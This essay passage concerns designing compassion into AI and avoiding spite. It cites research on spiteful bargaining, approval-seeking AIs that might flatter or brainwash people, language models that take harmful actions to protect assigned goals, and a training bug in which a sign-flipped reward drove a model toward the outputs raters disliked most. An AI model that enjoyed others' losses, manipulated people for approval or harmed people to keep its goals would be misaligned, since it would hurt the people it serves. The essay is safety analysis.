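A reputation for spite can be useful. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide £10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. Suppose the responder values each pound the proposer gets at minus 50p. An offer of £3 leaves him with £7, so it is worth £3 − £3.50, or −50p, to her, and she rejects it. She accepts only offers above about £3.33. A proposer who knows this will offer her more than he would offer someone who cares only about her own money.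 If the responder instead valued each of the proposer's pounds at plus 50p, she would accept even an offer of nothing, and a proposer who knew that could keep the whole £10.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) considers this objection. It defines spite as a preference, at least in some conditions, for frustrating other people's preferences as an end in itself. The Center's researchers are interested in reducing spite because spiteful AIs might get into catastrophic conflicts. They acknowledge that other AIs might offer worse deals to an AI they perceived as less spiteful, but they expect the effect to be fairly small, partly because others may not know enough about an AI's preferences to react to the change. Overall, they think reducing spite is "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative".

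Their reply is weaker if AIs can inspect each other's code, since the change would then be easy to see. But inspection would also allow a better solution, in which an AI could follow a rule of rejecting any offer below £4 and others could check that it would. It would bargain at least as well as the spiteful responder without enjoying anyone's loss. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists a similar problem for further work: how to design punishment policies that let AIs deter others without encouraging vengefulness.

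Anger at wrongdoers raises much the same issue. People sometimes punish a cheat even when they lose by it, and satisfaction at his suffering may help motivate them. A compassionate AI would have to punish him despite its sympathy, because it expected the punishment to prevent more harm than it caused. That takes foresight, so anger may be a useful shortcut for people who plan badly, but it seems less necessary for an AI that plans well. An AI that disliked punishing would also have a reason to stop when further punishment did no good, which angry people don't always do.

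Sympathy creates another weakness. Byrnes points out that if you care how people feel, they can manipulate you with emotions they have or pretend to have. The enemy setting offers some protection, because once you see a manipulator as an enemy, his distress no longer moves you. An AI whose *f* was always positive could still protect itself against faked emotions by learning to recognise them, which would bring *p* back to zero. It would have more trouble with a man who really was miserable whenever he didn't get his way. It would need to consider what giving in would teach him and how it would harm everyone else.

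Byrnes is more worried about what an AI with sympathy and nothing else would do. It would want people to feel as much pleasure and as little displeasure as possible, and might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. He thinks the wish for approval works against such behaviour in humans, because it leads people to respect what others want and to take pride in being honest and helpful. He therefore wants to balance sympathy with the wish for approval, rather than with spite. But an AI that craved approval could flatter people or brainwash them into admiring it, and he doesn't know where the right balance lies.

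### Hostility learned for a purpose

An AI with the enemy setting removed could still be pleased by other people's misfortunes if it gained from them. Suppose it regards a competitor as a friend, with the usual *a* = 0.5 and *f* = +0.8, and he is upset at losing a contract, with *p* = −0.6. His distress gives it −0.24, but winning the contract gives it +0.5, so it is pleased overall, at +0.26. If the accounts based on comparison or self-interest are right, much human gloating works this way, and editing *f* would not affect it.

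*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) models the choices of language models and isn't meant as a design for an AI, but it shows how an agent could gain from another's loss without negative altruism. The altruism weight runs from 0 to 1, so it can't make an agent spiteful. A separate weight on inequality runs from −1 to +1, and a negative value means that the agent likes a larger gap between its own payoff and its partner's. Suppose an agent with no altruism values each token of the gap at half a token, and it has ten tokens while its partner has six. If the partner loses two, the gap grows from four to six, and the loss is worth one token to the agent. A designer who checked only the altruism setting wouldn't see that the agent gains when its partner loses.

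Some current language models make choices that look spiteful. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) had eight models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, divide points between themselves and another model. Some gave up points of their own to reduce the other's advantage, while others took as many as they could. When asked about envy directly, the models mostly denied it. Language models learn from text written by people who both console and gloat, so they could have picked up either behaviour by imitation, without any circuit like Byrnes's.

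The game is weak evidence of spite, however. In one version, a model could choose among these results:

| Own points | Other model's points | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | −2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | −2 | 4 |
| −1 | −6 | 5 |

The more points a model gives up, the bigger its lead. The researchers described the game as an evaluation and told each model whether it was ahead or behind, so a model that chose the bottom row might have been trying to win by as much as possible. The game also didn't involve the other model's feelings, so it can't show whether a model enjoys another's displeasure.

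A better test would offer a model the same harmful action in two situations, one where it helped the model achieve its goal and one where it didn't. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) provides a measure for the first situation, the probability that a model prefers a harmful action to refusing when its assigned goal is at stake. A model that did harm only in that situation would be treating harm as a means to its goal. If it also gave something up to do harm that achieved nothing else, that would look much more like spite.

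Harm done as a means to an end can be just as bad for the victim, but it is easier to prevent by changing the situation. If the competitor's loss no longer brings the AI a contract, the AI has no reason to want him to lose, whereas an AI that was rewarded by his distress would still want it.

### One wrong sign

An AI needs to recognise suffering to relieve it, but the same information would help an AI that wanted to cause suffering. A programmer could accidentally turn the first kind of AI into the second. Suppose the designers correctly set negative values of *f* to zero but elsewhere recorded displeasure as a positive number. A friend's suffering would then produce 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = +0.24 instead of −0.24. Removing the enemy setting wouldn't prevent this mistake, because the error isn't in *f*.

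OpenAI researchers made a similar mistake when training a language model on people's ratings of its text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) reports that a code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty for straying from ordinary language. The model therefore still wrote natural text, but training pushed it toward whatever people rated worst. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when given an innocent opening to continue. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed only when it had finished.

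The bug shows that a system that has learned what people object to can produce exactly that if its reward has the wrong sign, although nobody was suffering in that experiment and the model was tiny by current standards. An AI with a reversed reward would look for ways to cause suffering, whereas an indifferent one might cause it as a side effect. The forum post *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* lists the power of sadism separately from that of other preferences that could lead to suffering on an astronomical scale. Byrnes says his plan still lacks, among other things, extra protections against such outcomes, which people in the field call s-risks.

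This isn't a good reason to give up on copying compassion. Any AI that understands people well will be able to recognise suffering, even if its designers gave it no compassion. Compassion adds a direct connection between that knowledge and the AI's rewards, so the sign of that connection needs more checking than most code.

Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting anyone who rates the text stop the training when something looks wrong, as workers can on a Toyota assembly line. Designers could also test the reward function before training by running it on scenes of people who are clearly suffering and checking that every reward is negative. The scenes should include people the AI has reason to dislike, because a reward function with the human enemy setting intact could pass a test that included only friends and strangers.
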